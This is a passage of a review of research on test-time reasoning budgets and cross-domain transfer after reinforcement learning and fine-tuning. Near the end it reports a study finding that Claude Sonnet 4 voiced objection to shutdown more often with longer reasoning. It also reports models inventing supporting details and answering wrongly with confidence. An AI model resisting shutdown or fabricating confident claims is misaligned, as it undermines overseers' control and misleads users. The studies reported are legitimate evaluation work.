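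The gains disappeared at higher levels. On greatest common divisor problems, accuracy at level five stayed at 3%, whether training had covered levels one and two or one to four. The fixed limit of 6,336 tokens per response may have mattered here. Level five uses numbers of 25 to 30 digits, for which Euclid's algorithm, the usual method, takes about 50 long divisions, and the limit leaves little room to write them all out. Because the experiment didn't test a larger limit, it can't show whether the model lacked the method or ran out of space.

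Training raised accuracy on the individual skills, for example from 13% to 69% on rotated polygons, but typically added less than 6 points on compositional problems, which combined two skills. Two combinations gained more, about 8 and 15 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced both training skills with unrelated ones, accuracy on the same two test sets fell by 18 and 3 points. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper gives no error bars and each set had only 20 to 50 problems, so a gain of 15 points could be as few as three more correct answers.

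On transformative problems, accuracy after training was often zero, and in one case training lowered it. The model learned to find the rank of a matrix by standard step-by-step elimination, and its accuracy on ordinary matrices rose by 56 points. But on matrices with a regular pattern that makes elimination unnecessary, its accuracy fell from 70% to 40%. Training seems to have strengthened the model's habit of using elimination at the expense of a shortcut it could previously find.

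These training experiments did not vary the thinking budget. In a separate test on four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, Sun and colleagues raised the number of sampled answers from 1 to 32. On a problem about distributing letters among boxes, the extra samples helped at moderate complexity, but at level six no sampled answer was correct. The models' training data are unknown, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

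### Learning to combine skills

Other experiments had better results with composition, and the main difference seems to be whether training includes any composed problems. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used string functions to test whether a model that knows two functions can learn to apply one to the output of the other. They found that composition learned through reinforcement learning on one task transferred to another task where the model had never practised it, provided that the model already knew that task's individual skills. Training the model to imitate text with the same data did not have this effect. The paper also reports that the trained model's lead in pass@k could shrink on easy problems but widened greatly on difficult ones, so the training did more than make existing solutions more frequent.

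*Select and Improve* (2026) qualifies this. Its problems chained several calculations over a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements), some computing a function's output and others recovering its input. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations worked well if earlier supervised fine-tuning had included some chains of two. Without them it brought no improvement, although the model could do each calculation separately. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues. One likely explanation is that RLVR has no success to reinforce if the model never manages to chain three calculations.

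This would also explain the weak compositional results in OMEGA, where the model practised each skill only in isolation. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that practice on composed tasks also improves the individual skills, but practice on individual skills may not be enough for composed tasks. The string experiments of Liang and colleagues suggested the same for supervised fine-tuning.

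Transfer depends on how a problem's parts are combined as well as how many there are. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle problems with more numbers than those in training, and expressions with structures they hadn't seen. They learned balanced expressions such as (8 + 2) × (9 − 4) before deeply nested ones, and remained weak when the nesting was on the right, as in 50 − (6 × (9 − (4 + 2))).

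The effect also appears in larger pretrained models, which eases the concern about results from tiny ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next, and tested models on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 69% accuracy after training on pairs, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on single problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. Like the other results on composition, this one compares training methods and does not show how much a model would gain from a larger thinking budget.

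### Accuracy by length of reasoning

One experiment does relate accuracy to the length of the chain of thought. Javanmard and colleagues tested whether their theory, that longer reasoning hurts performance when training has missed a skill, holds for a real language model. They chose two problem families from OMEGA, greatest common divisors and polynomial roots, because training on one does not help with the other. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each family with reinforcement learning, tested both copies and the original model on the greatest common divisor problems, and grouped the answers by the length of the reasoning. The percentages in brackets are the shares of test problems in each group.

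| Further training | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 2,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.39% correct (30%) | 27.2% correct (70%) |
| Divisors | 75% correct (15%) | 38.4% correct (85%) |
| Polynomial roots | 29% correct (32%) | 20.83% correct (68%) |

The model trained on polynomial roots scored 1.4 points below the original when it reasoned briefly and 6.4 points below when it reasoned at length. Javanmard and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning improves performance when training matches the test and lowers it otherwise.

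The table can't establish this, because the models set the length of their own chains. Harder problems tend to produce longer chains, according to the paper, so the right-hand column probably contains harder problems. If longer thinking caused the difference between the columns, it would hurt the model with the right training most, since that model drops by 37 points. Its lead over the original also shrinks from 45 points to 11. The groups also contain different problems for each model, since the divisor-trained model answered 15% of them briefly, compared with 30% for the original.

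Weighting the two columns by their shares gives an overall accuracy of about 28% for the original model, 44% after training on divisors and 23% after training on polynomial roots. Training on the wrong family therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by about five points, but this difference doesn't measure the budget gain. To measure that, an experimenter would have to test each model on the same problems at several imposed lengths. The lengths would also need to span a wider range, since 2,000 characters is only a few hundred tokens.

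### When derivation gives way to guesswork

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) looked at how a model's method changes on unfamiliar problems. In each prompt, the model is given the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, along with one of the function's outputs, and has to find several different inputs that produce that output.

One of the functions takes a ten-digit string, adds the first and last digits, and replaces the first digit with the remainder after dividing that sum by five. It also replaces each middle digit with its remainder after division by five, and drops the last digit. Suppose the model has to find an input that produces 424331344. It can copy the last eight digits of the output into the middle of the input, then choose first and last digits that add up to 4, 9 or 14. So 4243313440 and 3243313441 both work. Pang and Wang call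 this approach derivation. The alternative is enumeration, in which the model guesses a complete input, checks it and tries another if it fails. Only about one in two million ten-digit strings would work here.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on 18 functions and kept six others for testing. Training outputs had four to six digits, and each problem asked for two inputs. On the six unseen functions, with the same lengths and number of answers, the model was about 91% accurate, so it had not merely memorized individual functions. Four further test sets were harder:

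- three to six answers instead of two
- outputs of six to ten digits
- both of these changes together
- new functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length, like the one above

Accuracy stayed above 80% when the problem only asked for more answers but fell to 6% on the functions that change the length. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, labelled the method used in every response and agreed with human labels on 96 of 100 samples. By these labels, the model used derivation in 85% of responses on the easiest test but in less than 50% on the three hardest sets, so it often failed to use a good method where it was most needed. In most of the failures, the model got stuck in a loop, listing possible digits until it reached the token limit.

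Pang and Wang did not vary the thinking budget at test time, but these loops suggest that the test-time scaling curve on such problems should be nearly flat for a model that guesses. At 30 tokens per guess, finding one valid input in the example would take about 60 million tokens on average, while deriving one takes a few hundred. Doubling a limit of 8,192 tokens would make almost no difference, especially as the loops often repeat earlier guesses. Extra tokens might still help a model that derives the input, by letting it finish or check a long calculation.

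The remedy was to add problems with exactly one answer, such as inverting a function that reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit, so that they made up half of the training problems. The new problems were not consistently harder than the original ones, and they resembled the test problems less, because every test problem asked for several answers. Yet across three runs on the length-changing functions, the average share of derivation rose from 48% to 93% and accuracy from 5% to 22%.

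Pang and Wang explain this by how much each step narrows the search. Let $p(s_t)$ be the probability that the model will finish with a correct answer, given what it has written up to step $t$. In their simplified account of reinforcement learning, the credit that a step receives is

$$A_t = p(s_{t+1}) - p(s_t)$$

Working out a digit rules out nine-tenths of the remaining candidates and considerably raises the probability of reaching the correct answer, while a failed guess rules out only one candidate and hardly changes that probability. RLVR rewards only the final answer, but on average over many attempts it still favors the more informative steps.

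The contrast between the two methods is greatest when only one answer exists. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 possible five-digit inputs are valid. A model that makes 50 guesses will find a valid one about 22% of the time, so training will sometimes reinforce guessing. If only one input is valid, 50 guesses succeed 0.05% of the time, and almost all the reward goes to derivation.

As predicted, two other changes that penalize guessing increased the share of derivation. One forbade certain digits in the answer, and the other cut the token limit during training from about 8,000 to 5,000. Training with a smaller token budget can therefore lead a model to use its test-time budget better. Simply adding more functions with several answers did not help, which is evidence against greater variety as the explanation.

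Even with the better method, the improved model failed on nearly four-fifths of the length-changing problems. When one-answer problems made up three-quarters of the training set, the model used derivation even more often but was less accurate than when trained on an equal mix. It made more mistakes in carrying out the method, for instance in modular arithmetic, and sometimes gave too few answers.

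Before the original model had written any reasoning, a simple classifier could predict its eventual method from its internal states better than chance. With the mixed training, prediction became reliable only after the model had gone through the function's code. The original model may therefore have chosen badly because it settled on guessing before it had examined the problem, in which case extra time afterwards would be of little use.

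These results all come from one base model, which Pang and Wang chose because the task was at the edge of its ability. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 27% on the familiar kind of problem after training, too low for a useful test. Qwen3-4B reached 98% after 20 training steps, but Pang and Wang did not test whether it would also fall back on guessing when the problems became harder. The collapse could be common among models that have only just learned a task and rare among those that have mastered it.

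The mixed training also helped somewhat outside the synthetic problems. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 35.1% before training, 35.9% after training on problems with several answers, and 39.8% after the mixed training. But some of these benchmarks are very small. On the 2025 AIME, which has 30 problems, the increase from 3.3% to 10% is a change from one correct answer to three.

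## Accuracy in new domains after training in one

Mathematics, code and science are harder to control than generated string puzzles, but they are closer to what developers train on and what people ask about. Several groups have trained language models to reason in one domain and tested them in others with a fixed thinking budget, so their results measure accuracy but not the gain from a larger budget. The results are still relevant to longer thinking, because a model without a usable method in a domain has little to gain from thinking longer.

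### Mathematics training and the Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that had already gone through reasoning training and did well at maths. They sorted twelve benchmarks into three groups: maths; other reasoning, such as coding, science questions and planning; and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage. For each group $g$ of $n_g$ benchmarks, they averaged the relative change in score, where $s_b$ is the model's score on benchmark $b$ before reasoning training and $s'_b$ is its score afterwards:

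$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b \in g}\left(\frac{s'_b}{s_b} - 1\right)$$

The Transferability Index expresses this as a percentage of the change in maths:

$$\mathrm{TI}_g = 100\times\frac{\Delta_g}{\Delta_{\text{maths}}}$$

An index of 50 means the relative gain was half as large as in maths, and a negative index means the model got worse.

On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models in the main comparison had a negative index, while four of the five RLVR models had a positive one. On other reasoning tasks, eight of the nine SFT models also improved. The comparison is not quite fair, because all the RLVR models started from plain pretrained models, while seven of the SFT models started from versions already tuned to follow instructions, which had more existing ability to lose.

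Huan and colleagues therefore trained the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in both ways on 47,000 maths problems. The solutions for SFT came from a larger model. The table shows average accuracy.

| Tests | Before | After SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Little reasoning needed | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The paper gives 60.0% for RLVR on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0%. The two methods differ most on tasks that need little reasoning, where the index is −41.2 for SFT and +29.3 for RLVR. On coding, accuracy rose from 29.7% to 40.6% after RLVR and fell to 21.9% after SFT.

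The raw scores are a better guide than the index, which divides by the starting score and so overweights tests on which the model started low. Accuracy on one set of planning questions rose from 10.7% to more than 65% with either method. Without that test, the average relative gain on other reasoning is about 26% for RLVR and slightly below zero for SFT. Similarly, a single test of conversational questions accounts for almost nine-tenths of the RLVR model's score of +29.3. The index also becomes huge when maths barely improves, which is why a second SFT model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, scored +741.5 on other reasoning.

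### Does SFT overwrite other abilities?

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to SFT overwriting what the model already knew, since SFT trains it to imitate another model's text instead of reinforcing its own attempts. They measured how far each model's next-token probabilities had moved from the original using the KL divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. On instruction-following prompts, it was 0.283 for the SFT model trained without long reasoning and 0.019 for the RLVR model. When asked to write a resignation email, an SFT model trained on long reasoning favored words suited to a maths solution, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

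Their measure of change in the models' internal states fits this explanation less well. On tasks that need little reasoning, the average shift was similar after SFT on long reasoning (38.2) and after RLVR (36.9), but the SFT model lost about 25 points while the RLVR model gained about 8.

SFT may also need more training before it helps in other domains. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues found that as SFT on long chains of thought continued, accuracy in other domains first fell, then recovered and improved. Huan and colleagues trained for only one and a half passes through the data, so they may have stopped before accuracy recovered. Ren, Wang and colleagues also found that training on verified solutions brought consistent gains across domains, while training on poor ones did widespread harm. Even the successful training made the models less safe.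 *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) and *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) also report that SFT can generalize as well as reinforcement learning, given suitable data. The training method alone therefore does not determine whether reasoning transfers.

Reinforcement learning in a new domain can also reduce accuracy in an earlier one. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RLVR on science questions, and it then scored 38.3% on GPQA. Further RLVR on maths reduced its score to 25.4%, about what guessing would achieve on GPQA's four-option questions. When trained on maths first and then science, the model scored 40.8%.

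### Domains that gain from training elsewhere

Training a model to reason in one domain raises its accuracy in some other domains more than in others. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled problems in maths, code, science, logic, simulation (working out a program's input or output without running it) and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. Accuracy in maths, code and science rose after training in other domains, but accuracy in logic, simulation and tables rose little unless the training included them. Training on a mixture of all six domains gave about the same accuracy in each as training on that domain alone, and sometimes higher.

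Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern with 5,000 training problems per domain. Their logic problems involved working out who is lying, and they used 36 types of puzzle. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the first to the last training step.

| Training domain | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
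| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic puzzles about liars improved the model's accuracy in maths almost as much as training on maths problems did. However, the model solved 98% of the logic test after training on logic, and no more than 33% after training on anything else.

Both groups suggest that pretraining explains the pattern. Qwen models were probably pretrained on a lot of maths, so RLVR on any subject may elicit methods they already have, while unfamiliar puzzles require new ones. Cheng and colleagues looked for further evidence in pass@k. On AIME problems, the original 7B model caught up with the trained one at 64 samples, which suggests that training mostly made existing solutions more frequent. On Zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house, training on all six domains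 increased the number of problems the model could solve at all. The 32B results fit this explanation less well, because the trained model stayed ahead of the original on AIME too.

Neither group measured how much of each domain the models had seen in pretraining. Test difficulty is an alternative explanation. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training in other domains raised scores more on easy maths and coding tests than on hard ones, and hardly at all on the tests with the lowest starting scores.

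The models' responses became longer after training on maths or science, but shorter after training on code, logic or tables. Training a model to reason in a new domain therefore doesn't necessarily teach it to think for longer there.

Results for training on maths alone are less encouraging. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), Tan, Geng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on maths problems collected by Cheng and colleagues. Accuracy rose on other maths tests but stayed nearly flat on coding and science, and some of the larger models got worse at Zebra puzzles. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) also reports small losses outside maths throughout training, starting at 0.3 points after 100 steps.

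These findings conflict with the large coding gain that *Where and What to Reward?* reported from maths training. The difficulty of the maths problems may be one reason. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on a harder selection of maths problems, its AIME score was 5.9 points higher than after training on the full range, but its HumanEval score was 9.2 points lower. Tan and colleagues used the harder selection. They also limited responses to 4,096 tokens, half the limit in the other study. They followed each model through training, whereas Cheng and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average across domains, which favors positive transfer.

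The direction of transfer also varies. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that maths was the most useful domain to train on but the hardest to improve by training on other domains, the opposite of what the pretraining explanation would suggest. However, it compared guaranteed minimum accuracies, which may not rise and fall with measured accuracies.

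### From puzzles to mathematics

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) introduced a library of more than 100 problem generators and used it to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of problem at a time. Training on algorithmic problems raised accuracy in algebra from 24% to 53% and in geometry from 1% to 23%. Training on games raised accuracy in algebra by 22 points, but training on algebra or logic changed accuracy on games by less than a point. On ARC, where the model infers a rule from example grids, accuracy fell by about two points after training on algebra or games.

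The gain also depended on the starting model. Training on generated maths problems raised Qwen's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 48.5% to 58.2%, but raised the score of a Llama model of the same size only from 45.1% to 46.2%. One would expect this difference if the training mainly elicits methods learned in pretraining and the two models learned different amounts of maths there.

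In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on puzzles alone could help a model with much harder maths. They started with a 7B Olmo 3 model that had been through general SFT but no reinforcement learning. They first fine-tuned it on verified solutions to four kinds of grid puzzle, then trained it on similar puzzles with RLVR, using no maths problems in either stage.

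| Stage | AIME 2025, one attempt | OlymMATH-Hard, one attempt | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.4% | 1.5% | 16% |
| Puzzle SFT | 27.0% | 2.7% | 23% |
| Then ordinary RLVR | 29.6% | 2.8% | 29% |
| Or RLVR with a novelty bonus | 28.5% | 3.2% | 36% |

Most of the improvement on AIME came from SFT, which is further evidence against the claim that only reinforcement learning transfers. Training on puzzle solutions also lengthened the model's chains of thought on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level maths problems, from about 3 identifiable segments to about 20. They now included checks, hypotheses and some backtracking. The model therefore learned from puzzles to spend more test-time compute on maths, and its results improved. This comes close to showing that the benefit of longer thinking transfers, but Maniparambil and colleagues did not test any one model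 at several compute budgets.

Ordinary RLVR then made the model pursue one approach for longer, while hypotheses became 70% rarer and backtracking 80% rarer. The novelty bonus was meant to preserve hypothesizing and backtracking, which a model needs when its first approach fails. It gave extra reward to correct puzzle solutions containing tokens to which the SFT model assigned low probability. Pass@32 was seven points higher than with ordinary RLVR, or seven problems out of 100. Restored backtracking can explain only part of this gain, because just three of the 24 successful attempts at problems that only the model trained with the bonus solved contained one of the recovery patterns the researchers looked for.

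The starting model had already learned maths in pretraining and SFT, so the experiment shows that reasoning habits can carry over to a subject the model knows. It does not show that they can replace missing knowledge.

### Gains from answer format

Some apparent transfer comes only from better answer formatting. A grading program usually looks for the answer in a particular place, such as a box or a pair of tags, and marks it wrong if it isn't there. Yang and colleagues' model began at about 10% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give an answer the grader could read. After training on maths it scored 19.6%, still below chance. The gain is therefore poor evidence of better scientific reasoning.

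Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, applied the same RLVR training to two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Maths training raised the plain pretrained version's accuracy on Zebra puzzles from 0.3% to 21.5%, but the accuracy of the version already tuned to follow instructions fell from 31.5% to 29.7%. The training probably taught the first version to present its answers properly and taught neither version much about the puzzles. The choice of starting model can therefore determine whether an experiment shows transfer.

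The wording around the question can matter even more. Li and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version on logic puzzles with one prompt template. It solved 73.2% of 500 maths problems with the same template, but 1.8% with Qwen's usual template. Their maths training raised the pretrained version's score on HumanEval from 70% to 82% but lowered it from 65% to 39% on MBPP, another test of short Python programs. Format may also explain this difference.

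One remedy is lenient scoring, which accepts a correct answer wherever it appears. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes a study in which reinforcement learning raised strict accuracy far more than lenient accuracy, and another in which part of the gain remained when the researchers controlled the prompt format. Format is also a less convincing explanation when the starting model already formats its answers correctly. Li and colleagues' instruction-tuned version, for example, improved from 69.0% to 73.2% on the maths problems after training on logic puzzles, compared with a 12-point gain for the pretrained version.

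Unreadable answers would also distort a test-time scaling curve. Suppose only 40% of a model's answers are in a readable format, regardless of the token budget or whether the answer is right. A true gain of 30 points from a larger budget would then be measured as 12. If training in another domain fixed the format, the measured gain would rise to 30, even though the model had become no better at using the extra tokens.

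## Raising the thinking budget outside the training domain

The most direct test of transfer is to give one model the same questions several times, changing only its thinking budget. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Yong et al., 2025) applies this test to s1. The developers of s1 fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct, a general multilingual model, on a small public set of 1,000 English problems with chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1. Most of the problems were in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

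Yong and colleagues tested s1 on Global-MMLU, a translated collection of exam questions in many subjects, with chain-of-thought limits from 500 to 8,000 tokens. A higher limit raised accuracy on STEM questions by 11.5 points. The largest gain outside STEM was 3.2 points, in business. In medicine, accuracy rose from 73.0% at 500 tokens to 73.8% at 4,000, then fell to 71.0% at 8,000.

They also used two tests of cultural common sense. FORK asks in English about food customs around the world, and COPAL-ID asks in Indonesian about causes and effects in local settings. More thinking did not improve accuracy on either test, and it lowered accuracy substantially on FORK. Yet s1 was more accurate on both than the Qwen model it was fine-tuned from, so fine-tuning helped in this unfamiliar domain even though a larger thinking budget did not.

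s1's training on STEM could explain why a larger budget helped more there, but so could the questions themselves, which need more working. A limit of 500 tokens will interrupt a physics calculation more often than the recall of a drug's side effects, so raising the limit would help more in STEM whatever the model's training. Separating the two explanations would require a second model trained to reason about medicine but not STEM. The fine-tuning may also have damaged s1's medical knowledge, since its accuracy in medicine was up to nearly 10% lower than the original Qwen model's, even in English and French.

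### The same mathematics in other languages

The gain from a larger thinking budget did transfer to maths problems translated into other languages, though translation changes neither a problem's domain nor its method of solution. Yong and colleagues tested s1 on MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems that people had translated into ten languages. Raising the limit from 500 to 8,000 tokens improved the 14-billion-parameter version's average score outside English by 9.4 points. All versions with at least 3 billion parameters gained, but the 1.5-billion version improved by only 1.8 points.

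The chains of thought suggest that the model reasoned in English, the language of its fine-tuning, and needed the question's language only to understand what was asked. For questions in the four languages that Yong and colleagues examined, at least 92.5% of the sentences were entirely in English, and most of the others quoted a phrase from the question and then interpreted it in English. Understanding the question can still be a serious obstacle. When reasoning in English, the 14B model solved 94.4% of the problems in English but 59.6% of the same problems in Swahili.

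Forcing the model to reason in Swahili lowered its accuracy on the English problems to 84.0%. Swahili reasoning also used about 3.5 times as much computation as French reasoning, probably because the tokenizer splits Swahili into more tokens. The same token limit therefore allows less reasoning in Swahili than in French.

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, found much weaker transfer. They built MCLM, a set of competition-level maths problems in 55 languages, and trained a 1.5B reasoning model on 100,000 examples with translated questions. Raising the model's budget from about 2,000 to 8,000 tokens added about 20 points on the 2024 AIME in English, but an average of only 1.94 points in the other languages. Accuracy fell in some, such as Latvian and Romanian. The English figure is uncertain because the test has only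 30 questions, and a 20-point gain is six more correct answers. The average for the other languages is more reliable because it combines about 1,600 answers.

Yong and colleagues attribute the disagreement to model size, and the small gain of their own 1.5B model supports this. Son and colleagues had also warned that their result might not hold for much larger models. But the two experiments also used problems of very different difficulty. In a separate experiment, Son and colleagues tested the same model on easier and harder problems, sampling several answers and using a learned scorer to choose one. More samples helped consistently across languages on the easier half of their translated problems. On the AIME problems, more samples helped in English but helped little or not at all in most other languages.

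The range of budgets also matters. Without a set budget, the 14B version of s1 wrote about 1,900 tokens per MGSM problem, so a limit of 500 would have cut off many of its chains. When Yong and colleagues used "Wait" to extend the chains to about 2,350 tokens, average accuracy went from 80.9% to 81.0%. Most of the gain across languages therefore came from giving the model enough tokens to finish, and almost none came from extending its chains past their usual length. Neither group tested a larger model on competition problems in many languages, so it is unclear whether size alone would remove the gap that Son and colleagues found.

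### Questions that depend on a fact

Some questions require little reasoning because the model either knows the answer or does not. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on such questions without access to a search engine. They raised the thinking budget through effort settings, token budgets or adding "Wait" to the model's reasoning, and told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

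More thinking did not consistently improve accuracy for most of the models. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest effort as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed on any of the three tests. On FRAMES, a test that requires combining several facts, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort but nothing more at high effort. Two Gemini 2.5 models improved by over 6 points on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but not when it then doubled. The smallest budgets had often stopped them before they finished.

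A model's accuracy can stay flat while the frequency of its wrong answers changes. Zhao, Hooi and Ng define the hallucination ratio as the share of all questions that a model answers incorrectly. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 50. If it then attempts 25 of the declined questions and gets them all wrong, its accuracy stays at 30%, but its hallucination ratio rises from 20% to 45%.

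On SimpleQA, the hallucination ratio rose with more thinking by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers, 95% were to questions it had declined to answer at the lower effort. The ratio fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and over 12 for a 14B model distilled from R1, mostly because they declined more often. In about 90% of the cases where one of these two models stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined to answer rather than answering correctly.

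Longer chains may also make a model more confident in a bad guess. In one example, gpt-oss-20b first wrote that a researcher had received an award "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and became fairly confident in the date. Zhao, Hooi and Ng compare this with confirmation bias in people. They also report that wrong answers first appeared 17% of the way through the chain at high effort and 46% of the way through at low effort. The timing is weaker evidence, because the high-effort chains were over eight times as long, so their wrong answers probably appeared after more tokens.

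There is a mathematical reason why thinking cannot supply a missing fact. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of an obscure person whom the training text never mentions. The model can list dates and argue for each of them, but everything it writes comes from the same weights, which contain no information about the right one. Let $c$ be the question, $A$ the correct answer, $\hat{p}$ the trained model, $T_k$ everything the model writes within a budget of $k$ steps, and $\hat{R}$ its final answer. Then

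$$I(A;\hat{R}\mid c)\;\le\; I(A;T_k\mid c)\;\le\; I(A;\hat{p}\mid c)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The right-hand side does not depend on $k$, so a larger budget cannot raise the limit. If there are $m$ equally likely answers, Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum error rate:

$$\Pr[\hat{R}\neq A\mid c]\;\ge\;1-\frac{I(A;\hat{p}\mid c)+\log 2}{\log m}$$

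If a model has no information about which of 365 possible days is a person's birthday, its error rate is at least 88%, however long it thinks. The bound is loose, since a blind guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time.

The argument applies only to facts that the model cannot infer from others. If it knows that someone turned 40 in the year of a particular election, it can work out the year of birth, so thinking may help. This may be why some models improved a little on FRAMES. The argument also stops applying once the model can look things up. Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts. With a search tool, more test-time compute raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and halved its wrong answers. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left its accuracy unchanged and increased its wrong answers by over 10 percentage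 points.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning does harm

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. They tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, they requested different reasoning budgets. In the natural setup, they mentioned no budget, sampled five answers to each question and compared those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning.

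Only the controlled setup measures the budget gain. The natural setup rules out differences in difficulty by comparing answers to the same question, but a chain may be long because the model has already made a mistake.

In the simplest task, the model must say how many fruits someone has after a prompt such as "You have an apple and an orange". The answer is always two, but the prompt also contains irrelevant probabilities or lines of Python code. With no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. In the controlled setup, longer reasoning reduced its accuracy to 85–90% with the probabilities and to about 80% with the code, as it tried to use everything in the prompt. o3 improved with more reasoning on the code version. R1's accuracy fell the most, from 70% to 30% with five irrelevant statements, but only in the natural setup.

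A variant made trivial questions look like famous paradoxes. For example, one question described the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and asked how many rooms there were. Claude Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate with longer reasoning and often began working through the paradox's complicated solution. Adding more irrelevant statements helped, especially for o3, apparently by making the paradox harder to recognize.

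In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours spent studying predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Results for other models varied, and Qwen3-32B's predictions improved. When the prompt included 8 or 16 students with their actual grades, every model made smaller errors and the decline largely disappeared.

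The remaining reasoning task used 200 Zebra puzzles. In the controlled setup, Claude Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered, R1 became less accurate, and o3's results were mostly too noisy to show a trend. In the natural setup, all three models did worse in their longer answers, where they often tested one hypothesis after another and doubted deductions they had already made. The models had 16,000 tokens for reasoning and even the largest puzzles need only about 6,400, so lack of space was not the cause.

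Gema and colleagues also asked models whether they would object to being shut down. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed no objection fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning got longer. The share rose slightly for o3, from 72% to 76%. These questions have no correct answer, so the results measure stated preferences, not accuracy.

Most of these tasks are more misleading than unfamiliar. Models that can count two fruits without reasoning have the necessary skill, but the prompts are out-of-distribution in format because most of their content is irrelevant. In a typical maths problem nearly every number matters, so the habit of using all of them helps in training but does harm here. This explanation needs qualification, because Gema and colleagues found no decline on standard arithmetic tests, one of which adds irrelevant sentences to school maths problems.

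The grades task lacks information, which the example students then supply. Zebra puzzles are not new to R1, since its reinforcement learning included grid-deduction puzzles. Longer reasoning can also do harm on the kind of problem that reasoning models practise most. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two 32B models were most accurate on AIME problems at about 12,000 tokens and got worse beyond that. The experiments by Gema and colleagues therefore show that extra thinking can do harm, but not that unfamiliarity is the reason.

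### Other tasks and newer models

Planning and spatial reasoning are closer to maths because the question usually contains everything needed to answer it. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested nine models on eight tasks, including scheduling meetings, navigating mazes, finding the shortest tour of a set of points, and satisfying many logical conditions at once. Reasoning models did better than conventional ones on every task, but their advantage varied widely between tasks and shrank as problems got harder. On the 2025 AIME, R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet for about the same accuracy.

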